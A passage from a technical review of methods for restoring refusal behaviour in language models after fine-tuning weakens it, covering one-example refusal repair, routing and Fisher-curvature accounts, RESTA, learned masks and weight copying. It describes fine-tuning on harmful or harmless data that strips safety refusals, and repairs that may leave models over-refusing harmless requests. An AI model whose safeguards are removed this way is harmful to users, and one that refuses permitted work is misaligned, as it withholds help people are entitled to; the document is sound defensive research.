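The choice of example matters. After training on a refusal to write ransomware, the model answered about 54 more requests harmfully than it did after training on the best examples, but even that refusal undid 83% of the damage. Across the 11 category examples, ASR averaged 7.4%, a recovery fraction of 0.92. Most of the repair therefore comes from training on some refusal, and the rest comes from choosing it carefully.

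What makes an example good is less clear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general refusals work better than specific ones, but their best example is about bypassing security checks, which is not much more general than a question about fraud. They also tested only one example per category, so the differences could come from either the wording of the answers or the subject.

In a further experiment, the content seemed even less important. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from public safety datasets and ran the selection again. The example it picked from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was the request "Tell me something bad" with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for." The answer doesn't mention harm or rules, and it doesn't refuse. Yet the example reduced the ASR to 0.0% for both Llama models and to 11.7% for Qwen. Mistral's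 ASR was higher, at 19.6%, but still below the original model's rate.

They also tried answers from four different models and got similar results. In the paper's list of these examples, GPT-4.1's answer declines to help bypass security checks, but the question beside it asks for help getting away with a crime. This may be a printing error. If it isn't, the repair can work even when the answer doesn't match the question.

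Any short, unhelpful answer might therefore repair the model. Training the damaged model on one harmless question with an equally short, unrelated answer could test this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

### Why more examples can be worse

Zhang and colleagues damaged the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with a mixture of database queries and 100 harmful examples, then repaired them with increasing numbers of safety examples. One safety example was enough to bring the attack success rate down to the original model's level. Further examples barely reduced it, and accuracy on database queries began to drop noticeably, so they concluded that using one example was best.

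Bianchi and colleagues saw no comparable loss of ability when they added up to 2,000 safety examples to general training data, probably because their models were also being trained on other tasks. In a repair made afterwards, every update trains the model to refuse, so a longer repair makes the model more likely to forget the task.

The experiment does not show whether the loss comes from the number of examples or the amount of training. If every repair made ten passes, a repair with more examples also trained the model on more text and may have made more weight updates. Ten passes through 100 examples show the model a refusal 1,000 times, compared with ten times in the one-example repair. One pass through ten examples would also show it a refusal ten times, and might give the benefit of variety without the extra training.

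### A gradient with few directions

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair through the gradient of the safety example, which determines how each weight should change to make the refusal more probable. For each of the model's weight matrices, the gradient is a matrix G of the same shape. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simpler matrices:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one direction of change to the weights. Its singular value, σ, is the size of the change in that direction, and the terms run from the largest to the smallest. The share of the gradient's "energy" in the first k directions is

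(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all the σ²)

Of the thousands of possible directions in each matrix, the first 20 held 86% of the energy in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

The researchers then compared the main directions of one example's gradient with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set. Their overlap score runs from 0, for unrelated directions, to 1, when one set of directions contains the other. The selected example scored between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the model. They argue that different refusals all change the weights in the same few directions, so training on one refusal can have the same effect as training on many.

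These measurements support the explanation less than they seem to. The gradient of an ordinary weight matrix is a sum of one simple term per token, so it cannot have more directions than the text has tokens. A short answer about cooking would also have a gradient with few directions. (The first 100 directions held only 95–98% of the energy, which does not fit this limit exactly, perhaps because of longer inputs or rounding errors.) The paper gives no figures for harmless examples, which it would need to show that the concentration is special to safety.

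The overlap score also ignores sign. A gradient and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1, although one makes refusals more likely and the other makes them less likely. Zhang and colleagues state that safety gradients point almost opposite to harmful ones, but they do not report the measured angle. They also give overlap scores only for the three general examples, which all worked well. The malware example would have been a better test, because its gradient should overlap less with the average if overlap explains why a repair works.

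Their best evidence is an experiment that edits the weights directly. They took the first k directions of the safety gradient and changed each weight matrix W of the damaged model without further training:

new W = W − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Here η is a learning rate and α sets the strength of the edit. When α is 1, the edit is a single ordinary training step restricted to k directions. According to the main text, 20 directions were enough to restore the original level of safety, but the appendix describes refusals as nearly matching the original with 50. Either way, the experiment shows that changing a few directions is enough to repair the model. It doesn't show that the original safety training used those directions, or that the edit restored what fine-tuning had removed.

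The edit worked best at a moderate strength, α. In a Llama-2-7B-Chat model damaged by database queries and harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed fairly high when α was small and dropped to near zero once α passed 0.8. When α exceeded 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task performance fell rapidly.

### Safer than the original, or more likely to refuse?

Over-refusal could also explain why models given the ordinary repair had lower ASRs than the originals. This happened in every setting Zhang and colleagues tested on Llama, Mistral and Qwen. After damage from 100 harmful examples, the repaired Mistral model gave harmful answers to about 24 fewer requests than the original, the Qwen model to seven fewer and the Llama model to five fewer. A difference of five or seven requests could be due to chance in a single experiment, but chance is unlikely to explain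 a difference in the same direction in every setting.

The selection method was supposed to reproduce the original model's responses to harmful requests, including any harmful responses. A repaired model that refuses more often than the original does not do this, even if the extra refusals are welcome. The repair may have added a new tendency to refuse on top of the old one.

In one of the paper's sample questions, the models were asked how to make a pipe bomb. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined and explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model said "Sorry", declined without explanation, and ended with "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost the same as the last sentence of the repair example. On this question at least, it had learned the style of its single training example rather than returning to the original model's way of refusing.

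Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that fine-tuning on safety data that repeats standard refusal templates often causes over-refusal, where models decline harmless requests. They found that safety data was much less varied than general instructions, with about a quarter as many distinct word pairs relative to its length. One answer repeated ten times is even less varied, though ten updates may be too few to cause the same problem.

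Zhang and colleagues did not run an over-refusal benchmark, and their appendices mention over-refusal only in connection with strong edits to the weights. Their other tests rule out indiscriminate refusal. After the repair, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 7.16 out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. This matched the original model's score, and a model that refused ordinary questions would have scored much lower. But they did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which XSTest covers. The version of *XSTest* from AIMS, a Stanford lab, has 450 items that pair harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Running it on the original and repaired models would show whether the lower ASR came with more refusals of harmless requests.

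### A less successful re-test

A later experiment casts doubt on the claim that one example is enough regardless of the damage. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared the one-example repair with their own method. They damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B by full fine-tuning on three harmful datasets of different sizes, with five passes through each. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, and used classifiers to judge the answers. The paper gives the percentage of safe answers, which the table converts to ASR.

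| Harmful examples | Llama, damaged | Llama, repaired | Qwen, damaged | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Shadow Alignment) | 82 | 0 | 97 | 64 |
| 500 (PureBad) | 90 | 33 | 95 | 47 |
| 1,000 (SafeRLHF) | 89 | 87 | 98 | 98 |

The first Llama result matches what Zhang and colleagues found. The last row conflicts with their results, because they completely repaired the same Llama model after damage from 1,000 harmful examples. Repair was also incomplete when the fine-tuning data combined PureBad with dialogue summaries, database queries or mathematics. The repaired Llama model had an ASR between 53% and 67%, and the repaired Qwen model between 60% and 93%.

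The intensity of the harmful training may matter more than the number of harmful examples. When Li and colleagues damaged Qwen with 30 passes through the 100 examples instead of five, its ASR after repair rose from 64% to 77%. The number of examples can't fully explain the results, because Qwen recovered better from 500 examples than from 100, and the three datasets differ in content as well as size.

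A rough calculation shows why intensity could matter. With the kind of optimiser that Li and colleagues used, one update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so ten updates at 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move it by about 0.0002. If the damaging run used 32 examples per update, five passes through 1,000 examples would take about 156 updates. At Li and colleagues' learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, those updates could move a weight by about 0.008, or 40 times as far. The repair does not have to reverse all of that movement, but ten small updates may be too few after a long run. Zhang and colleagues give a learning rate for their repairs but not for the damaging runs, so it is unclear whether they tested such a case.

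Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that rival methods fail, and they may not have found the best settings for this one. They say they implemented each rival method from its official code or paper. Their version also completely repaired Llama after 100 examples, which suggests that it worked as intended, at least in the conditions closest to the original experiment.

Their results on task performance mostly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. In 11 of 12 cases, the one-example repair changed accuracy by no more than about one point. The exception was Llama fine-tuned only on database queries, whose accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. Llama lost only a point when harmful examples had been mixed with the queries, so the drop may be specific to that run. A provider would still need to test task performance after each repair, which takes longer than the repair itself.

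Li and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses far more data. It trains a small LoRA patch in advance on 5,000 harmful requests, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and the provider then adds the patch to each customer's model. TRACE reduced the ASR to 0% on the six model–dataset pairs in the table above. This result depended on how the patch was trained, not only on the amount of data. During training, TRACE damages a copy of the original model a little at a time and adjusts the patch at every stage. Patches trained only on the undamaged model, or only on the final damaged one, left ASRs of 84% and 91% in a test where the full method reached 0%. Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on borderline requests either, which they leave to future work.

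## Repairing the damage done by harmless data with 10 to 50 examples

Most of the models in the one-example experiments stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmful examples. A customer can also cause this unintentionally by fine-tuning a model on ordinary data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Guo and colleagues report that 10 safety examples restore refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 are enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Their explanation is that the damaged model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but its last layers no longer turn the distinction into a refusal.

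### Three starting points

The researchers began with three versions of each model: one as its developer had released it, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. The larger set paired harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, with refusals written by GPT-4o. Both versions with extra safety training had an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI.

They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca or on Dolly, another collection of general instructions. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI in percent. Every run updated all the weights, except the runs in the last column.

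| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 Alpaca | 100 Dolly | 5,000 Alpaca | 5,000 Alpaca, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

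Extra safety training gave little protection. After fine-tuning, the versions given 256 examples were worse than the stock models in every column, and those given 10,000 were better in some columns and worse in others. The method of safety training didn't seem to matter much. Guo and colleagues trained another Llama version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another instead of imitating a single answer. Its ASR rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000.

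The measured damage depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the ASR of a version given 10,000 safety examples from 9.5% to 53.0%, close to the stock model's 55.2%, so it roughly cancelled the extra safety training. On HEx-PHI, fine-tuning left both models far less safe than stock.

### What the repairs restored

To repair the damaged models, Guo and colleagues trained them on safety examples alone. In models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR to 0% in both model families. For the versions that had started at 0%, this is a recovery fraction of 1. They say that 50 safety examples were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, but they don't give the final ASR.

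The repair training was much gentler than the fine-tuning that caused the damage. The paper lists five passes, eight examples per update and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its recovery training. If both repairs used these settings, 10 examples took 10 updates and 50 examples took 35. Full fine-tuning on harmless data had used five times that learning rate, with 25 updates for 100 examples and 1,250 for 5,000. By the rough calculation used earlier for Li and colleagues' re-test, the 10-example repair could move a weight at most about a twelfth as far as the 100-example fine-tuning had, and the 50-example repair less than a hundredth as far as the 5,000-example fine-tuning had. So neither repair can have worked by restoring the original weights.

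The most practically useful results come from models fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples, because those models had kept most of their general knowledge. Repair with 50 safety examples lowered none of their scores on MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions) by more than 0.7 points. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples gave less useful models. The Llama version given 256 safety examples had dropped from 66.5 to 30.6 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. The repair restored its refusals but raised its MMLU score only to 32.7. In the versions given 10,000 safety examples, the repair also lowered BoolQ scores, from 66.5 to 55.8 for Llama and from 78.6 to 65.5 for Qwen.

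These scores are weak evidence about over-refusal. Guo and colleagues ran the benchmarks with a standard program that normally compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers. A model that refused every question in conversation could still score well, because it never has to write a reply. Zhang and colleagues tested their repaired models on open-ended questions, but Guo and colleagues report no such test after repair, and they give StrongREJECT results only for models before repair. Some of the repaired models may therefore have learned to refuse far too much.

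### The routing account

According to Guo and colleagues, a model learns to represent harmful content while training on ordinary text, before any safety training. Safety training then connects these representations to refusals, a connection they call routing. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this connection but leaves the representations mostly intact. A small repair would then be enough, because it only has to restore the connection.

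Independent work supports the claim that the representations survive. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of three models on harmful and harmless requests. At the last word of the request, the activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text between the request and the answer, it mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

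To check that these were different signals, they asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness signal to the models' activity pushed the answer from "No" towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal signal generally left it at "No", which is consistent with that signal making a model decline a request without changing how harmful it judges the request to be.

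Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to comply with harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. The refusal signal also changed little, which is consistent with the earlier logit-lens result, where compliant words overtook refusal words that were still gaining strength. Fine-tuning on harmless data plausibly also leaves the harmfulness signal largely unchanged, but this experiment did not test that.

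There is also some evidence that models form refusals late. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, reports that the separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked at layer 9, while the change in activity that accompanied refusal kept growing, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Activity in these networks tends to grow with depth anyway, so the increase probably overstates the difference. But the harmfulness and refusal signals also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which a general growth in activity would not produce.

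### Fisher curvature

To find where fine-tuning had disturbed the routing, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher curvature, which describes how strongly a model's answers react to a small change in its weights. For a small change Δ,

D(original ‖ changed) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before, and F is the Fisher matrix. A small step changes the answers a lot in directions where the curvature is high, and hardly at all where it is low.

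The researchers estimated F separately for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful requests with their refusals. For each refusal, they computed g, the gradient of its log-probability, and averaged the products ggᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of this average is the curvature in the most sensitive direction.

Extra safety training lowered this value roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix, while it kept falling in the middle layers. (An MLP is the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time.) The increase was only about 1.2-fold when the researchers measured it on science questions instead of harmful requests. They concluded that harmless fine-tuning had made the final step towards refusal unusually fragile.

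I would expect part of this pattern whatever the mechanism, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

The 100 requests came from the 10,000 that the researchers had used for safety training, so the model had already learned those refusals and their gradients had to be small. When fine-tuning made the refusals less likely, the gradients grew again. The 11.2-fold rise is therefore partly another measure of the lost refusals, but this doesn't explain why curvature rose only in the last layers.

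A bigger problem is that the high curvature appeared only after the damage, so it can't have made the models fragile. By the formula above, the hundredfold drop in curvature should have made the safety-trained models much harder to disturb than the stock models, yet 100 harmless examples broke them about as easily.

One experiment does favour the curvature explanation. Guo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ASAM, a training method that steers the model towards weights where curvature is low. After 100 Alpaca examples, the versions given 10,000 safety examples had an ASR of 42.1% for Llama and 24.5% for Qwen, compared with 59.6% and 67.5% under ordinary full fine-tuning. But ASAM also preserved more of the models' MMLU scores, so it may simply do less damage in general.

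### Copying activity between models

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see whether the behaviour follows. Guo and colleagues took the version given 10,000 safety examples and the same model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. They gave both the same harmful request and copied one layer's activity, at the point where the answer begins, from the safe model into the damaged one. Their measure was the refusal margin, m, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliant word:

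effect of a layer = (m after copying − m damaged) / (m safe − m damaged)

The final layer's effect was 0.969, the 96.9% restoration mentioned earlier. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliant words.

As explained earlier, copying the final layer's activity was almost certain to restore the margin. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn more generally that activity copied at a late layer reflects the computation in all earlier layers.

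The weaker effects at earlier layers are more informative. If the damaged model's later layers receive healthy activity and the model still tends to comply, those layers have probably changed. But the researchers copied activity at only one position, so the later layers could still use the damaged model's activity at all the other words in the request.

Other studies give reasons to doubt that only the last layers matter. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces refusal in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, to a component in an intermediate layer that starts the process and later components that amplify it. The first component contributes little directly to the output, so a search for the largest effect could easily miss it.

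Copying weights instead of activity would be a better test. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for instruction following, copying the weights of individual components from a trained model into its base version. The weights that seemed to carry the ability were in early layers, while later components gathered the signal and turned it into text. Guo and colleagues do not report putting the original weights of the last layers back into the damaged model to see whether refusals returned.

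### Starting the answer with an apology

In the test described earlier, beginning the answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% for the damaged Llama version given 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% for the version given 10,000.

The first result is weak evidence that any safety training survived, because the method also works on base models. When Qi, Panda and colleagues made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B begin with "I apologize", the models' ASRs fell to 14.4% and 14.1%, well below the 34.85%. The 2.12% is stronger evidence, because the base models got that low only with a longer opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", which left them at 2.1% and 1.0%. Some of the larger round of safety training may therefore have survived, though the two studies used different models and judges.

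### Was only the routing damaged?

The routing account works best if fine-tuning removes refusals and leaves other abilities alone, which does not fit the stock Llama model well. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples, a loss of almost a third of its margin over guessing, and to 28.0 after full fine-tuning on 5,000. The version given 10,000 safety examples lost 16 points after 100 examples. Guo and colleagues seem to have used that version to measure curvature and activity, so some of the changes they found could come from this wider damage.

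Qwen is a better example of selective damage. After 100 harmless examples, the stock model complied with most harmful requests, but its MMLU score had fallen by less than five points. LoRA did far less harm with 100 examples, but with 5,000 it raised the ASR of the Llama version with 256 safety examples from 0% to 58.8%, while lowering its MMLU score by only two points. Repeating the measurements on that model would show more clearly whether a loss of refusals alone is detectable in the last layers. Guo and colleagues note that they tested only mid-sized models and that larger ones may behave differently.

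### Why the dose rose with the damage

In this study, the number of safety examples rose fivefold when the amount of harmless data rose 50-fold. Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship with harmful data. Their single safety example repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat within ten passes, whether 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples had caused the damage.

The difference may be smaller than it looks, because 10 and 50 are amounts that worked, not the least that would have worked. Guo and colleagues report no repair with 10 examples after 5,000 harmless ones, and none with fewer than 10 after 100. The number of examples also exaggerates the difference in the amount of training:

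| Repair | Safety examples | Weight updates | Learning rate | Farthest a weight could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002 |
| Guo and colleagues, after 100 harmless examples | 10 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 |
| Guo and colleagues, after 5,000 harmless examples | 50 | 35 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00035 |

The last column is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so it is only a rough upper limit. By this measure, the one-example repair was a larger dose than the ten-example repair.

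If more safety examples are needed, the most likely reason is that the damage is more severe. Harmless data raised the ASR to between 7.6% and 45.2% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, while full fine-tuning raised it to between 57.6% and 85.7% in Guo and colleagues'. The damage to other abilities differed even more. Fine-tuning on database queries left Llama-2-7B-Chat's MMLU score unchanged at 45.8, whereas fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered the Llama-3.1 models' scores most of the way to chance. In Li and colleagues' re-test, one safety example was not enough after heavier training, which also suggests that severe damage takes more examples to repair.

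ASR is a poor measure of the severity of the damage. In both model families, it was about as high after training on 100 harmless examples as after 5,000, so a provider could not use it to decide how many safety examples to add. A model that has lost most of its abilities may get a lower ASR because it writes fewer answers that a judge would count as harmful.

The choice of examples may also matter. Zhang and colleagues searched for an effective example, and their less suitable ones left an ASR of up to 16.4%. Guo and colleagues describe no such search, and a larger set would protect them against a poor choice. The type of damage also differed. Harmful examples train a model to comply with the same requests that a safety example trains it to refuse, so one refusal may counteract many of them. No safety example counters harmless data this directly, although Zhang and colleagues repaired the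 milder damage from harmless data with one example.

Zhang and colleagues' own theory allows for some increase. Under strong assumptions about the shape of the training loss, they prove that the number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to

log((L₀ − L\*) / ε)

Here L₀ is the damaged model's loss on the safety data, L\* is the lowest possible loss, and ε is how close to it the repair must come. If ε is 0.01 and the starting gap L₀ − L\* grows from 1 to 10, the limit on the number of updates rises by only half. A tenfold difference in damage could therefore seem to have no effect on how much repair is needed, particularly if every repair runs for ten passes. Repairing the same damaged models with 1, 10 and 50 examples, while holding the number of updates constant, would show whether severe damage requires more examples or just more training.

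## Restoring weights from the original safe model

A provider that fine-tunes a model usually still has the original, so it knows the value of every weight before fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. Restoring all of these values would bring back the refusals but erase what the model learned about the customer's task. The difficulty is separating the changes that weakened refusals from the changes that taught the task.

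### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced an early method of this kind, called RESTA. It treats the damage as a movement of the weights in an unsafe direction, and moves them back:

repaired weights = damaged weights + γ × safety vector

safety vector = original weights − unsafe weights

The number γ sets the strength of the repair. The unsafe weights come from a version of the original model that no longer refuses harmful requests, which Bhardwaj and colleagues made by fine-tuning the original model on 100 harmful examples. Subtracting the base model's weights instead would mix two effects, because RLHF makes a model more helpful as well as safer.

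A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows the arithmetic:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe counterpart | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Safety vector | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Damaged model | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Repaired model, γ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The repair returns b to its original value and lowers a by 0.1. If fine-tuning raised a by 0.5 purely to learn the task, the repair undoes a fifth of that learning. If 0.1 of the rise was part of the damage, the repair is exactly right. The weights alone are not enough to determine which is true.

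The right value of γ is also unknown. If fine-tuning moved the weights by λ times the safety vector in the unsafe direction, the repair leaves (λ − γ) times the vector uncorrected. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout, which is too weak to fully correct any model with λ above 0.5.

They combined RESTA with an existing technique called DARE (drop and rescale), which removes some of the changes that fine-tuning made and enlarges the rest. The idea is to leave fewer changes that oppose the safety vector. With a drop rate p of 0.3, each change has a 30% chance of being reset to zero, and DARE divides the surviving changes by 1 − p, or 0.7, so that the average change across many weights stays the same. In the example above, fine-tuning changed b by −0.2. If DARE drops that change and keeps the change to a, b returns to 1.0 before the repair begins, and the change to a grows from 0.5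 to about 0.71.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming tasks, and school mathematics. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to three sets of harmful questions. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average ASR from about 1.5% to 18.6%, and RESTA with DARE lowered it to 5.1%, a recovery fraction of 0.79. RESTA without DARE lowered it to 6.2%, so DARE contributed little.

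For full fine-tuning, the paper reports a fall from 9.2% to 1.5%, which would be a complete recovery, but two of the three averages behind these figures do not match the individual results in its tables. Recalculating the averages for RESTA without DARE gives a fall from 10.9% to 2.0%, a recovery fraction of 0.95. The repair reduced task performance by an average of 2.4% after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

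The safety vector worked less well in other languages. Its 100 training questions came from an English benchmark. On a Chinese translation of that benchmark, RESTA lowered the ASR of LoRA models from 55.1% to 37.8%. The original model's ASR was 15.3%, so the recovery fraction was 0.44.

None of the fine-tuning data in these experiments was harmful. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat models whose safety was more heavily damaged, and the published settings barely worked. One model had learned to write database queries from a dataset that also contained 1,500 harmful examples, and RESTA lowered its ASR only from 59.6% to 56.4%. Yang and colleagues then made the unsafe counterpart more unsafe by training it for more passes and updating more of its weights. The resulting safety vector lowered the ASR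 to 0.3%, but RESTA with these stronger settings badly hurt performance on three of the five tasks they tested.

### Learning which changes to keep

RESTA adds its vector to every weight, including weights that matter only to the task. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, start from the original model instead and decide, weight by weight, how much of the fine-tuning to let back in:

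repaired weights = original weights + m ⊙ (damaged weights − original weights)

The mask m has one entry per weight, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry of 1 keeps the change from fine-tuning, and an entry of 0 restores the original value. In the two-weight example, a mask of (1, 0) would give weights of 1.5 and 1.0, which keeps the fine-tuned value of a and restores the original value of b.

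Yi and colleagues learn the mask from pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. They use DPO to adjust each entry's probability of being 1 so that the repaired model prefers the safe answers. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so training uses values in between. The final mask can keep those values (a continuous mask) or round them (a binary mask). The training objective doesn't measure performance on the customer's task, so the method relies on safety and the task depending on different weights.

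The main test used WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which its developers had trained without refusals. Yi and colleagues first gave it safety training on 50,000 preference pairs, then damaged it by LoRA fine-tuning on the kinds of task Bhardwaj and colleagues had used. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each version's answers with those of the model before safety training. The safety columns below show how often, in percent, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each version more harmless, averaged over the five tasks. Higher is safer, and the figures are not comparable with ASRs. The last column shows the school mathematics score of the version fine-tuned on that task.

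| Version | CATQA questions | BeaverTails questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.8 | 8.7 |
| Damaged | 37.2 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| RESTA | 52.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Continuous mask | 70.1 | 28.3 | 12.2 |
| Binary mask | 77.1 | 33.7 | 10.5 |

The binary mask fully restored safety on one set of questions and recovered a little over half of the loss on the other, where RESTA recovered almost none of it. RESTA also erased all the model's gains in mathematics. The effect was more severe in a smaller model after full fine-tuning, where RESTA cut the mathematics score from 15.1 to 2.9, while both masks left it above 15. However, RESTA made the smaller model safer than the continuous mask did on the BeaverTails questions (44.4 against 38.7).

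### Copying back a few weights

Yang and colleagues also decide weight by weight, but they train neither the model nor a mask. They use the model's internal activity to find the weights worth restoring:

1. They give 256 harmful prompts to both the original and the damaged model. In each, they record the activity at the last token of every prompt, in a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. The average over the prompts is what they call the model's harmful direction.
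2. They measure how far the two directions differ, using a loss of −cos(original direction, damaged direction), and compute its gradient for each weight in the damaged model up to that layer.
3. A weight qualifies for restoration if gradient × (damaged value − original value) is positive. This means that the small change that would reduce the loss also points towards the original value.
4. Of the qualifying weights, they take the 0.2% with the largest gradients and copy their values from the original model.
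5. They repeat the process for up to 20 rounds, so at most about 4% of the weights change.

Suppose fine-tuning has raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.5. If its gradient is positive, lowering the weight would bring the harmful direction closer to the original, so the method may restore the weight to 1.0. If the gradient is negative, lowering the weight would move the harmful direction further from the original, so the method leaves the weight at 1.5.

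The copying may undo some of what the model learned about its task, so Yang and colleagues check the task score after five trial rounds. If it has dropped by more than 5%, they start again and add a rollback to every round. The rollback applies the same gradient method to 256 harmless prompts from the customer's data to find which copied weights matter most to the task, then returns 20% of the copied weights to their fine-tuned values. Only nine of the 125 models they repaired needed the rollback.

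An experiment on undamaged models supports the focus on internal directions. When Yang and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity for harmful prompts away from the harmful direction and towards the average for harmless prompts, ASRs rose from 0–11.7% to 45–82%. Refusals therefore depend at least partly on this activity.

The method's success does not fit easily with the routing account in the previous section. Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals to the last layers, but Yang and colleagues never change the last third of the network. Improved activations from the earlier layers may compensate for damage in the later ones. Differences in fine-tuning could also matter, since Guo and colleagues studied full fine-tuning on harmless data, while most of the models here were trained with a version of LoRA on data that included some harmful examples.

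### Results on 125 models

Yang and colleagues made the 125 models by fine-tuning five original models on five tasks, with five amounts of harmful data mixed in, from none to 1,500 examples. The originals were Gemma 2B, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, which have between two and 13 billion parameters. They used a classifier to judge the models' answers to 700 harmful questions.

The repair lowered the average ASR from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced task performance by an average of 2.93% in relative terms, so a score of 80 would fall to about 77.7. The five original models had an average ASR of 3.7%, so the recovery fraction is 1.07.

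This average includes models that needed little repair. Llama-2 7B, for example, still had an ASR of 0% after fine-tuning on four of the five tasks when the data contained no harmful examples. The models trained with 1,500 harmful examples are a better test. Their ASRs ranged from 40.6% to 64.0% before the repair and from 0.1% to 14.6% after it.

The loss of task performance is small partly because of the procedure. After the trial rounds, Yang and colleagues stopped each repair when the task score had fallen by 5% and kept the version from the round before. Difficult cases therefore tend to end in an incomplete repair rather than a large loss on the task. They found incomplete repairs mainly with classification tasks, where small changes to the weights disrupted performance more, so the copying had to stop early.

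As with the one-example repair, some models ended up safer than they had started. In a separate test, 100 harmful examples raised Mistral's ASR on HEx-PHI from 35.5% to 87.3%, and the repair lowered it to 1.8%. Every weight in the repaired model came from the original or the damaged model, both of which were far less safe, so combining them must have produced refusals that neither model gave on its own.

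The repair also moved the models' average activity on harmless prompts closer to the original harmful direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.76 to 0.87 in the original models and 0.84 to 0.94 in the repaired ones. Yang and colleagues argue that this shift led the repaired models to reject harmful prompts that the originals had misclassified as harmless. The shift could also make a model reject harmless prompts, but they did not test for this.

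### Is a safer original harder to restore?

Yang and colleagues concluded that recovery is harder when the original model is more strongly aligned. The repaired Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models generally returned to their original ASRs or fell below them. The two Llama-2 models had started at 0%, and in several cases the repair did not fully return them to that level. The researchers' explanation is that restoring perfect refusals requires finding the responsible weights more completely.

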